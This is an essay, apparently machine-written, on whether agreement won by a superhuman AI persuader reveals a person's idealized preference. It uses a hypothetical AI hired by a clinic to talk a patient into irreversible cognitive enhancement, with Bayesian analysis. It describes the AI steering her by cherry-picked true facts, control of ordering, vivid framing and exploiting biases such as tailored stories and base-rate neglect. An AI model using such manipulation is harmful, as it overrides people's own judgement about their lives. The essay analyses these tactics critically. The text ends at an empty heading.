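# When a Superhuman Arguer Could Persuade You Either Way: What Agreement to Enhancement Shows About Idealized Preferences

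## The refuser, the arguer and the idealized preference

A person's idealized preference is what they would want for themselves if they were better informed and reasoned better. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be wrong about their own good. Some writers on AI safety have proposed that a very capable AI should serve these preferences rather than people's literal requests. Nobody can observe an idealized preference directly, so an outsider has to infer it from what the person says and does. One natural piece of evidence is the person's answer after a long, well-informed conversation.

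Suppose a clinic offers Ines an irreversible cognitive enhancement that would raise her memory and reasoning well above their present level. She refuses. An observer who knows her thinks there is a 40% chance that her idealized preference is to accept. Ines then spends an evening talking with an AI that argues for accepting, and by the end she agrees. The AI is a superhuman arguer, meaning that it persuades far better than any human. This is a plausible extrapolation from present systems, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

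If the same AI, arguing for refusal, would have brought Ines to refuse, her agreement does not show that she had wanted the enhancement all along, in the sense that matters, and just needed a proper explanation. The persuade-either-way problem is that when an arguer could bring a person to either answer, the answer reached reveals little about the person's idealized preference.

### What a better-informed Ines would want for her

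Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, observed that people's wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, so wanting a thing is not enough to make it good for the person who wants it. To correct for this, he imagined giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's own constitution, capacities, circumstances and history. He then asked what the resulting person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition.

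Railton's example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell this by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows about the dehydration. Even after weighing how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, he would want Lonnie to drink them.

A+ is asked what he wants for A. Railton pointed out that A+ doesn't want more information for himself, because he already has all of it. Similarly, an Ines with unlimited powers of thought already has more than the clinic is selling. If someone asked what she wanted for herself, she would have no use for the treatment, and her answer would be no guide for the Ines who is still deciding.

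Even an idealized self can give bad advice. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a man whose strongest desire is never to become stupider than he was before, and who would rather die than decline. His idealized self keeps that desire. If asked what he would want if he woke up with the man's ordinary mind, the idealized self would choose death, because he would see the change as a catastrophic decline. But the man himself has lost nothing. An idealized Ines could make a milder version of this mistake and recommend the enhancement to reverse a loss that Ines never suffered. To avoid this, the post favours having the adviser suppose that she is, and always has been, in the actual person's condition. Ines's idealized preference is then what a fully informed Ines would choose for someone who has only ever had Ines's current mind.

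Railton added that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make such a claim true. Those facts give him his interest in clear liquids, and Lonnie-Plus's verdict merely registers them. By the same reasoning, Ines's idealized preference, assuming for now that she has exactly one, was settled before the AI said anything, and the observer's 40% is an estimate about that existing preference.

Work on AI safety reached a similar idea through a different question, which was what a superintelligent AI should try to do. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A because he asked for it would not really help him. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense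 in which Fred wants box B, since he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was.

The full proposal combines the volitions of all humanity, but only the single-person case is needed here. In its central wording, a person's volition is what they would wish if they "knew more, thought faster". The boxes illustrate knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagined someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. Other clauses refer to the person one wishes to be and to growth in the company of other people.

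In Railton's account, the better-informed version of a person advises the actual person, while Yudkowsky's extrapolates the person and uses the preferences that result. Both accounts require someone to specify an idealization procedure, a definite way of getting from the actual person to the better-informed one, such as learning certain facts in a certain order or hearing out certain arguments.

### Why a conversation looks like the way to find out

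A talk with a very capable AI closely resembles such a procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition of Yudkowsky's idea, lists the directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. In one of its examples, someone wants revenge on a rival family but would change their mind after a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. The AI could likewise tell Ines what is known about the treatment, answer her objections, and point out where a fear behind her refusal rests on a mistake.

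Conversation also matters for a philosophical reason. Shemmer (2011) argued in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a fully informed self could not reasonably want a person to acquire a desire that the person would be irrational to acquire. What the informed self could reliably convey to Ines therefore limits what it could reasonably want for her. If Shemmer is right, the content of the advice, as well as its delivery, depends partly on whether someone could explain the case for enhancement to Ines as she now is.

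In Railton's view, most people learn their interests by trial and error. Lonnie drinks milk and feels worse, then happens to drink lime soda and feels better. After enough trips he comes to want clear liquids when he is ill, perhaps without ever learning why. Ines cannot learn this way, because she cannot try an irreversible enhancement and then give it up. She has to rely unusually heavily on description and argument, so an arguer who is superb at both looks like exactly what she needs.

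Yudkowsky's notion of distance supports the same conclusion. A volition lies at a short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, as Fred would about the boxes. It lies at medium distance if the person would need extended education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. Ines has heard the clinic's explanation and refused enhancement. If her idealized preference is still to accept, it probably lies at medium distance or beyond, and the AI provides the extended argument.

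### What the arguer adds

The AI that talked to Ines informed her, but it also aimed for a particular answer and chose which facts to mention, in what order, and in what words. Neither Railton nor Yudkowsky included such choices in his description of idealization.

Richard Brandt explicitly tried to exclude such influences. In a 1979 book, he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* quotes his requirement that this process rely only on reflection on available information, "without influence by prestige of someone", and without evaluative language, outside rewards or punishments, or artificially induced feelings. Brandt feared that each of these could bring someone else's values into the result. A conversation with a famously brilliant AI breaks the rule about prestige, and an AI that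 is trying to win would probably also break the rule about evaluative language.

Selective evidence can mislead even when every statement is true. Yudkowsky later reused his two boxes in *The Bottom Line*, where their owners bid for the services of a clever arguer. The owner of box B bids more, so the arguer writes "and therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the foot of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out every sign that favours box A. A curious inquirer would instead list all the signs on both boxes and only then write down a probability, so that the conclusion depends on the boxes.

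*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a companion essay, works out the size of the effect in a simple case. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had picked those three flips beforehand, each head would double the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability would rise from 50% to about 89%. Suppose instead that the speaker wants the listener to believe the coin favours heads, and will name three heads whenever the ten flips contain that many. A coin that favours heads produces at least three 99.7% of the time, but a coin that favours tails also does so 70% of the time, so the same report raises the probability only to about 59%.

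The order in which a person receives information raises a further difficulty. Railton thought that a large change in belief might be built up from a series of small ones, so that one could work out step by step what A+ would want. But he noted that this depends on "a big 'if'", that the order of the steps makes no difference in the end. An arguer that controls the order can exploit any case where it matters. Railton also saw that giving a person the information might disturb their psychology and so change what someone was trying to measure. He had in mind a well-meant attempt at measurement, whereas an arguer with a target has a motive to cause the disturbance.

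Writers on extrapolated volition are aware of this, and they build an exception into the definition. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an article on the forum LessWrong, asks what a person would conclude after considering more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". It proposes to separate valid arguments from those that merely change minds, using standards that people themselves would endorse. This exception is right, but it does not help an observer much. Ines says yes whether she has followed a valid argument or the AI has merely manipulated her, and in either case she may find the conclusion obvious in retrospect.

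Among humans, Yudkowsky wrote, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too ready to interfere. This safeguard assumes that Fred can hear the argument and still disagree, which Ines may not be able to do against a superhuman arguer.

The AI's statements can still be informative. As *The Bottom Line* notes, if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Ines may learn true and important things about the treatment, but her final answer is doubtful evidence of her idealized preference.

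### Three questions about Ines

We can ask whether the enhancement would improve Ines's welfare and whether her idealized self would want her to have it. Railton gave both questions the same answer by definition, because he took a person's non-moral good to consist in what their fully informed self would want them to seek. But in the discussion below the 2007 blog post, its author imagines that learning all the facts about snails would somehow cause people to want to count blades of grass for its own sake. He thinks this would reveal a bug in human psychology and would give nobody a reason to count grass. If he is right, full information could make Ines want an enhancement that would not benefit her.

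Whether her agreement is evidence of her idealized preference is a different question from both. The hired arguer may be right about box B, even though his written conclusion shows only which owner bid more. Similarly, the enhancement may be good for Ines, and her idealized self may want it for her, even though her yes gives the observer no reason to think so. The persuade-either-way problem is about how far, if at all, her agreement should move the observer's estimate from 40%. If it should not move the estimate, it does not follow that Ines ought to refuse.

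The problem arises only if the AI could have persuaded Ines either way, in a strict sense. Given the beliefs, memories and mood she had before the conversation, she would accept if the AI argued for accepting and refuse if it argued for refusing, with the same time and means in both cases. Persuading Ines to accept and her brother to refuse would not show this, because the two may want different things. Persuading her one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday would not show it either, because on Tuesday she would already have heard Monday's arguments.

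Ines begins as a refuser, so the two tasks are not equally hard. The arguer has to change her answer to get a yes, but it gets a no as long as she is refusing at the end. Its ability to get each answer is also a matter of degree, so an arguer might be nearly certain to get the yes and only somewhat likely to get the no.

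## Why agreement is weak evidence when either answer could be produced

Let H be the hypothesis that Ines's idealized preference is to accept the enhancement. Before the conversation, the observer gives H a probability of 0.40. How much Ines's yes should change that probability depends on how often the AI would get a yes from someone in her position if H is true, and how often if H is false.

Suppose the AI has the job of arguing for acceptance, and would succeed 95% of the time if H is true and 90% of the time if H is false. These rates are made up, and estimating them for one real person is a hard problem of its own. Given the rates, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, yields the new probability:

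P(H | yes) = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.38 / 0.92 ≈ 0.41

An evening of brilliant argument has completely changed the person's mind, but their yes raises the observer's probability for H by only about one percentage point. The reason is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The observer's odds on H start at 2 to 3, and the yes multiplies them by 1.06, which is close to the ratio of 1 that would leave them unchanged.

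Suppose Ines had talked to a much weaker arguer, perhaps a counsellor at the clinic, who would succeed 60% of the time if H is true and 15% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, and a yes raises the probability of H to 0.24 / 0.33, or about 0.73. The counsellor gets a yes less often than the AI whether H is true or false, but a yes to the counsellor is much better evidence. A yes to the AI is weak evidence because the AI succeeds 90% of the time even when H is false. No arguer can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the AI's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.90, or about 1.11. Even an observer who doesn't know how often the AI succeeds when H is true can therefore be sure that her yes cannot raise the probability above 0.43.

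The AI's ability to get either answer bears on that second rate. If Ines has one idealized preference, an AI that could persuade her either to accept or to refuse could persuade her to give an answer her idealized self would reject. The observer cannot tell which answer that is, but now has a reason to think that an idealized preference against an answer does little to stop this AI from getting it. In the extreme case, the observer is certain that Ines would give whichever answer the AI argued for, so her yes was bound to come whether H was true or false, and the ratio is exactly 1.

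A refusal would have been more informative. The AI fails 5% of the time if H is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so if Ines had still said no, the probability of H would have fallen by fifteen points to 0.02 / 0.08, or 0.25, whereas a yes raises it by one point. But the AI fails only 8% of the time overall, so the observer should not expect such a large change. A failure by the counsellor would lower the probability of H by a similar amount, to about 0.24, and the counsellor fails 67% of the time.

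If we weight the probabilities after the AI's two possible results by how often each result occurs, we get the starting probability: 0.92 × 0.413 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.40. Yudkowsky derived the general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The probability a person holds before an observation must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after it, weighted by the chance of each. A large chance of weak evidence in one direction must therefore come with a small chance of strong evidence in the other.

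Yudkowsky takes his example of people breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. An observer makes the same mistake if they treat Ines's yes as proof that she had wanted the enhancement all along, but would have treated her no as a sign that she had not understood it yet.

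### The rule behind the arguments

The AI in this calculation resembles Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who wrote his conclusion first. Any connection between that conclusion and what is in the boxes was fixed when he wrote it, so the reasons he adds afterwards cannot strengthen that connection. The AI's conclusion that Ines should accept likewise came from its instructions, and three hours of argument do not make it better evidence about her.

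*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses the Monty Hall problem to show how much can depend on a speaker's rule for choosing what to reveal. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. In each of the following cases she sees the same empty room, but her best choice depends on the host's rule. If he always opens a door and always chooses an empty room, she should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If he opens a door only when she has picked the money, she should keep door 1.

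People often get the standard version wrong because they account for the empty room but ignore the host's choice. An observer who reasons only that Ines heard the arguments and agreed makes a similar error, because an AI picked those arguments and would have argued for acceptance whatever her idealized preference was. Her agreement would be good evidence if she had heard the arguments from someone who set out both sides.

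Ines may not be making this correction herself. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails. A reporter can list only those tails and, without lying, convince anyone who trusts her to be impartial that the coin nearly always lands tails. If Ines trusts the AI to be impartial and the observer knows that it had been told which side to argue, she may end the evening almost certain while the observer stays at 0.41.

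The facts the AI cites can still be evidence of what a better-informed Ines would want. Suppose Ines had refused because she thought the treatment would dull her emotions, and the AI showed her trial results to the contrary. The observer can look up those results, check whether the AI left out others, and raise the estimate accordingly. But that evidence comes from the trials, and it would be just as strong if Ines had read the results and still said no.

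### When weak evidence becomes almost none

In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) objected that Yudkowsky had overlooked how hard it is to make a convincing argument. For many false claims, a clever arguer "with ordinary resources" cannot make one. A convincing case from such an arguer is therefore some evidence for the claim, because true claims have convincing arguments within the arguer's reach more often than false ones do. The objection is sound, and the counsellor's rates of 60% and 15% are an example of it.

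But it depends on the arguer having limits. Suppose each line of argument has a 30% chance of persuading Ines if H is true and a 10% chance if H is false. Suppose also that the lines succeed or fail independently, and that the arguer can try a new one whenever the last one fails. How strongly a yes supports H then depends on how many lines the arguer has.

| Lines of argument available | Success if H is true | Success if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H after a yes |
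|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% | 1.04 | 0.41 |

Each line is still three times as likely to work if H is true. The yes loses its value as evidence because the observer learns only that at least one of the thirty lines worked, which nearly always happens.

An observer who could watch the attempts would learn more. If Ines agreed to the first line of argument, the ratio would still be 3, but if she agreed only to the sixth, after five had failed, it would be about 0.85, which counts slightly against H. But a superhuman arguer could probably predict which line would work on Ines and open with it, leaving no failed attempts to observe.

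Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gave a mathematical reason why arguers have had such limits. He considered a speaker who must choose which facts to present to raise a listener's belief in a claim to a certain level. He proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed selection is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The search is hard because each added fact can change what all the others suggest. Wojtowicz used this difference between finding and checking to explain why people accept other people's framing of events even when all the facts are public.

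The same difference helps explain why dkl9's reply works for human arguers. A human advocate can consider only a small share of the possible selections, so they usually succeed only where persuasive selections are common. If persuasive selections are more common for true claims than for false ones, the advocate's success is informative. An AI that can search far more widely will also find persuasive selections where they are rare. However, the proof concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz noted that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. When it is, even a mediocre arguer's success is poor evidence.

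An AI that states only true facts can persuade you of a claim only if some selection of those facts is persuasive, so its successes may always be at least slightly informative. This point stops being useful once nearly every false claim has at least one convincing case that the AI can find. dkl9 made a similar point, remarking that if it is typically easy to argue convincingly for something false, "you're convinced by the wrong things."

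Scott Alexander described being in this position in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals won him back, and he switched sides for several more rounds. He stopped mainly because he read other fringe authors, who were about as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, an argument's convincingness is no evidence that it is true, and one should keep one's earlier opinion.

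Alexander applied this policy only to fields that he knew little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and on ancient history he could defer to professors of archaeology. Ines can ask doctors about the treatment, but there are no experts on what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. When her agreement is uninformative, the observer is left with only the original 0.40.

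### What the arguer's choice of side can show

So far, the AI has argued for acceptance because someone told it to. Suppose instead that it first forms a view of Ines's idealized preference and then argues for the answer that fits that view. Suppose also that its view is right 90% of the time, whether H is true or false.

The observer now learns from the AI's choice of side, before Ines answers. The AI would argue for acceptance 90% of the time if H is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so its choice to argue for acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 9. That raises the odds of H from 2 to 3 to 6 to 1, and the probability from 0.40 to 0.857. If the AI still persuades her 95% of the time when H is true and 90% of the time when it is false, her yes raises the probability only to 0.864. The observer could have learned almost as much by asking the AI for its opinion, without the conversation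 taking place.

An AI that understands people extremely well could be an excellent witness to their idealized preferences, which may be why someone would feel that Ines's agreement must count for something. But the observer is then relying on the AI's testimony, which is only as good as the AI's knowledge and honesty.

Small doubts about the AI's accuracy or honesty make a large difference. If the AI is honest but right only 60% of the time, its choice of side raises the observer's probability from 0.40 to 0.50. If it is right 90% of the time when sincere, but there is a 10% chance that the clinic has set it to argue for acceptance regardless, the probability rises to 0.76. If that chance is 50%, the probability rises only to 0.54. Watching the AI persuade Ines does very little to settle these doubts, because a dishonest AI of the same ability could persuade her just as well.

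The side a hired arguer takes might still be weak evidence. Yudkowsky noted that box owners who expect to have a good case may be keener to hire the clever arguer, but that owners who fear their boxes are poor may bid more for him. Similarly, the clinic might send its AI mainly to refusers whose reluctance rests on a simple misunderstanding, or it might save the AI for people whose objections nobody else could answer. The AI's arrival would be evidence for H if it meant that Ines was in the first group, but probably evidence against H if it meant that she was in the second.

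### Persuading a listener who discounts correctly

If the observer can allow for the AI's aims, perhaps Ines can too. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far a persuader can move a listener who allows perfectly for the persuader's aims. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction from a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out, including which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

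The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best option is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. This happens 60% of the time, although she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

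The prosecutor can't do better than that, because the judge's possible beliefs after the investigation must average to the 30% she started with. The same rule returned the observer to 0.40. In general, if a listener starts at probability p and will act only at probability t or higher, no persuader can raise the chance that she acts above p / t. For the judge, this is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%.

Suppose that Ines also starts at 40% for H, that she would accept the treatment only if H came to seem at least as likely as not, and that she discounts correctly. No arguer could then get a yes from her more than 80% of the time. The AI in the opening calculation succeeds 92% of the time overall, so Ines cannot be reasoning this way. The observer's 0.41 leads to the same conclusion. If Ines said yes only when the evidence had brought her to at least 50%, her yes would bring the observer to at least 50%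 too, but it brings the observer only to 41%.

The AI's high success rate is not enough to show that Ines reasons badly, because she may have been close to accepting from the start. If 41% would have been enough for her, the limit is about 98%, and the AI's record is compatible with perfect reasoning. But very slight evidence would then have persuaded her, so her yes would give the observer only slight evidence.

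An arguer that can produce strong conviction in either direction is harder to explain away. If Ines starts out 40% sure that her idealized preference is to accept, and she discounts correctly, an arguer can succeed at most 44% of the time in making her 90% sure of that, and at most 67% of the time in making her 90% sure that it is to refuse. A conversation might convince her of either answer, but the arguer cannot decide in advance which one.

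In the prosecutor example, the law forbids hiding an unwelcome result. The AI may face no such rule, but this does not loosen the limits. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a persuader who must report the results gains at least as much as under any other form of communication, including those that allow lying or omission. A listener who discounts correctly knows that a persuader who can lie or stay silent may be hiding something, so she gives less weight to what she hears.

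If an arguer can make Ines confident of whichever answer it chooses, she is either failing to discount its arguments correctly or responding to something other than evidence. She need not be foolish, because economists have described several ordinary habits of reasoning that let an arguer exceed the limits.

One is to accept whichever story best fits what has just happened. In an example from *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024), a politician tells a voter before an election that the voting is fair, and also spreads a theory that it is rigged. The fair-vote story fits best if he wins, and the rigged-vote story fits best if he loses. Either way, the voter becomes more confident that he is the rightful winner, so her possible later beliefs no longer average out to her starting belief. Aina found that people are easier to manipulate like this the closer they start to even odds. In the simplest version,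 with two possible truths and two possible observations, a persuader can bring someone who starts at 50% to any belief, whatever she goes on to observe. Ines starts close to that, at 40%. The AI might tell her that if she feels calm about the treatment, she is ready for it, and that if she feels afraid, she is only clinging to what is familiar.

Another habit, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, is to give too little weight to one's earlier opinion each time something new comes in. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, gave this habit to the judge in the prosecutor and judge example and proved that the prosecutor then does better by presenting evidence in two steps than in one. Even an empty first step helps, because it pulls the judge's belief towards 50% and so closer to a conviction. One version of his formula replaces the earlier odds with their square root at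 every step. Under that version, Ines would go from 40% to 45% after one message containing no information and to 47% after a second, and a conversation lasting a whole evening offers many such steps.

These models cover a judge who learns new facts about the case, but much of what the AI gives Ines may be reasoning from facts she already has. A perfect reasoner would already have drawn those conclusions. *An Untrollable Mathematician* considers this problem in pure mathematics, where a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them by Bayes' rule as someone announces proven results. For a large class of such reasoners, a speaker who chooses the order of the announcements can drive a belief up and down as far and as often as the speaker likes, while saying only true things. Sam Eisenstat's remedy was to have the reasoner also assign probabilities to the sequence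 of announcements. The reasoner then treats each result as the next thing the speaker chose to say, much as a sensible contestant treats the host's open door, and no ordering can push a belief about an undecided statement arbitrarily far.

Ines would find it difficult to do the same, because she would need a good model of how a much more capable AI chooses its next sentence. Experience may not teach her how far to trust it, either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to trust accurate AI advisers more than inaccurate ones only if they saw the correct answers afterwards. Without this feedback, a consistently wrong AI still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Ines can't get this feedback, because nobody can show her the correct answer about her idealized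 preference before or after the treatment.

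## Whether there is one idealized preference to find

Every calculation so far depends on the assumption that Ines has one idealized preference, which her answer reveals well or badly. If she does, an AI that could persuade her to give either answer is a bad way to find out what that preference is. But she might also be persuadable either way because several acceptable idealization procedures lead to different answers, some to accepting the enhancement and others to refusing it. A procedure is acceptable if a careful person would have no good reason to reject it. In that case, a better method would not help, because she has no single idealized preference to find.

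The observer's 40% can allow for both possibilities. Suppose the observer gives a 25% chance that every acceptable procedure would end in acceptance, 45% that every one would end in refusal, and 30% that they would split evenly. An acceptable procedure picked at random then ends in acceptance with probability 0.25 + (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.40. If the observer could run such procedures on perfect copies of Ines, one acceptance would raise the probability that they all end in acceptance from 25% to 62.5%, and five in a row would raise it to 96%. But one acceptance and one refusal would prove that the procedures are split.

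Nobody has copies of Ines, so the observer has to rely on weaker signs, such as how the AI performs on questions that have a plain answer. If it can talk dehydrated travellers like Lonnie into drinking milk as easily as out of it, its general persuasive skill is enough to explain its power over Ines, and that power gives little reason to think she lacks a single idealized preference. If it can persuade Ines either way but not travellers like Lonnie, it becomes more likely that her idealized preferences split.

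The observer could also remove the faults of the conversation one at a time. People much like Ines could hear all the relevant facts, when rested, from someone who has no special prestige and isn't trying to lead them to a particular answer. If they then mostly reached the same answer, the AI was probably a poor way to find it. If their answers still depended on which facts they happened to hear first, there may be more than one answer to find. Two people who had reached opposite answers could then explain to each other how they got there. If each fully understood the other's reasoning and neither could find a mistake in it, more than one answer would seem likely.

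### Why acceptable procedures might disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for taking a split seriously in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers wrote an instruction to maximize paperclips into a slot in its design. Anyone can read the slot to learn what Clippy values, and can check that it still holds the same instruction after making Clippy far more intelligent. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits, principles and loyalties, and idealizing is meant to get something definite out of it. On this view, Ines's values, in the sense that matters, are whatever the idealizing procedure produces, so nobody can demand that the procedure leave them unchanged.

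We also can't identify the right procedure by its accuracy. We can tell whether someone is a good judge of the time by checking their guesses against a clock, but there is no independent standard to check a procedure's results against.

Some parts of Ines's refusal raise no such problem. If she refuses because she thinks the treatment dulls the emotions, and it does not, any procedure that teaches her the facts will remove that reason. Carlsmith suspects that idealization owes much of its appeal to cases like this, in which a person has a clear goal and a false belief about how to reach it. But suppose Ines knows everything about the treatment and is still torn. She wants to understand things that are now beyond her, and she also wants to remain someone her oldest friends would recognize. She can't learn from any trial result how much weight to give each wish. Carlsmith argues, crediting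 the tradition of David Hume, that if people can't work out what to want for its own sake from partial knowledge of the world, they can't work it out from complete knowledge either.

How she resolves the conflict may then depend on the order in which she meets facts, arguments and experiences. This is called path dependence, and it is common in ordinary life. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. They move to Delaware together, and soon this person is reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Ines might read the memoirs of contented patients first, and already half see herself as a patient by the time she thinks hard about friendship. Or she might think about friendship first, and read the memoirs having just decided what she could not bear to lose. Either way she ends up with the same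 facts, and nobody has lied to her or hidden anything.

Even a fixed list of facts in a fixed order can leave a person's idealized preference undetermined. Brandt's test requires that exposure to the facts be vivid. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that a person can represent the same facts in different ways, which can have different effects on desire. Suppose that one patient in twenty loses an old friend within a year of the treatment. Ines could vividly imagine the evening on which one such friendship ends, or a room of twenty patients, nineteen of whom have kept all their friends. Both pictures are accurate. If one turns her against the treatment and the other does not, the vividness requirement does not determine which reaction counts. An AI could therefore steer her by choosing the pictures, even if it had to state every fact in an order that someone else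 had fixed.

Carlsmith's best-known example is about how far full information might take a person from where they started. He thinks a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows the ordinary Joe its favourite world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that galaxy Joe cannot explain to him. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is kind of like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and adds that it is probably not conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see for himself, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously bad mistake. Joe would agree if he went through the same process. He cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious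 or has drifted away from everything Joe cares about, and Carlsmith doubts that there has to be an answer.

One solution would be to specify the correct procedure for idealizing preferences. Full information is a natural candidate, but a fully informed person would still have to choose between conflicting wishes. Many philosophers would have them adjust their principles and intuitions until the two fit, which requires a rule for how much to change each. Carlsmith considers borrowing the rules that work in science, where a preference for simple theories makes sense if the truth is often simple. But if there is no independent truth about what Ines should want, it is unclear why simplicity should matter in her case.

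Ines could instead choose the procedure herself. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about the treatment, and Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter by voting under the best rule. Her choice might depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. It would also be beyond criticism, because it would set the standard for judging everything else. Yet people sometimes start to doubt a method they trusted when they see that it would make them give up something they cherish.

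Asking which procedure an idealized Ines would choose is circular, because idealizing her already requires choosing a procedure. Adding more checks does not end the regress. If the answer is whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years of thinking, one can always ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

### Convergence, vagueness and votes

The procedures might still agree. Perhaps what Ines reads first makes little difference, provided that she avoids obvious blunders and continues for long enough. Carlsmith offers this possibility as a hope. Path dependence in ordinary life is some evidence against it, but not strong evidence, because people stop early. Someone who moved to Delaware and read Seneca has not also lived the other lives open to them and compared the results.

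Carlsmith's other reply is to tolerate the vagueness. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but he doubts that many of them want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they can. If he spent his life eating bricks, he would be making a mistake by the standards of every plausible idealized self.

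This reply is convincing about bricks, but it may not help Ines. A sensible observer who knows her well puts her two options at 40% and 60%. Procedures are most likely to agree when one option is absurd, and neither of hers is. If 95 out of 100 acceptable procedures led her to accept, denying that her idealized preference was to accept would be pedantic. But if only 55 did, the observer would do better to report the split, because saying that she had that idealized preference would be misleading.

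A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested idealizing in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it. Ines might first get a good night's sleep, then correct some factual mistakes, then spend a month talking with patients. She could trust each step more than a leap to a galaxy-sized mind. But the commenter conceded that even simple steps involve value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and an early step can strengthen some of them relative to others. A month with enthusiastic patients would strengthen Ines's curiosity but not her loyalty to her friends. An AI that chose the steps could exploit this and still get her sincere approval for each one.

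Another proposal is to let the different versions of Ines vote. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, applies this idea to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition for a single person. The method simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and make trades. The post stresses that this is a way for an AI to estimate what is valuable to someone, so it only has to be reasonably accurate, whereas a philosophical definition of a person's good must give a clear and plausible answer in every case.

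A parliament will always produce a decision, but the decision depends partly on its rules. Suppose that 60 of Ines's 100 representatives favour the enhancement. They win under a simple majority but lose if irreversible steps require two thirds, which is a sensible rule. The choice of members matters too. As crazy88 and the post's other author noted, if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane, a random selection could produce a parliament whose members are mostly insane. If the representatives are nearly unanimous, neither the voting rule nor the choice of members makes much difference. When they are closely divided, a vote gives Ines a fair way to decide, but it does not show that she had a single idealized preference before the vote.

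Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing. He thinks this holds even if every procedure converges, since a friend of his who learned that his idealized self was a villain like Voldemort could still reject that self and the process that produced it. If he is right, the evening's conversation may have helped create the preference that the observer was trying to detect. In that case, Ines would not have been mistaken about herself when she said yes. But if the AI could have led her to either choice, the clinic determined her choice when it gave the AI a side to argue.

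### Asking an enhanced mind about enhancement

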